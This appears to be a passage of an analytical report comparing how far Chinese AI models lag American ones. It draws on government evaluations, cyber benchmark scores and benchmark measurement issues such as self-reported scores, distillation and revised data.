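Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

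In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. NDTV described this as a general finding, but the institute had compared the models only on cyber tasks. The result is consistent with the four-month gap CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in cyber, but it doesn't show that the overall gap had become that small.

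The British and American institutes also jointly tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, that month. CAISI reported that it scored 32 percent on a benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so counting steps understates how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

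### What the measurements can miss

Developers can train a model to do well on a known benchmark, or accidentally include the answers in its training data. Chinese companies may be no worse about this than American ones. SPAR (2026), an online tracker with no named author, found that the scores companies reported for their own models were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold with the choice of metric, so a difference of a month or two between two estimates of the lag means very little.

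Chinese developers may also be training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined. By the formula used earlier, with compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold shortage should produce a lag of about 20 months, but CAISI measured a lag of about six months for Z.ai's model. More efficient methods, published research or distillation could explain the difference. If distillation explains much of it, part of China's apparent strength depends on access to American models, and the lag could grow if American companies managed to block that access.

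Every lag here is between models that people outside the company could test. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. When DeepSeek released V3 six days after the announcement, the best publicly available American model was about six points ahead, but o3 later scored ten points higher than V3. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though probably for less time, since they have been trying to catch up in public.

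Scores also change between editions of Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, has a score of 144.60 in one edition and 146.46 in a later one. This 1.86-point increase is larger than the one-point margin used to decide whether two models count as equal.

The 2024 estimates were less careless than they look in hindsight. In early May 2024, GPT-4 was almost 14 months old, and no Chinese model with an Epoch score had come within eight points of it. Anyone measuring the lag then could have calculated only that it would be at least that long. Schmidt's estimate of two or three years was a reasonable guess until DeepSeek-V2 came out.
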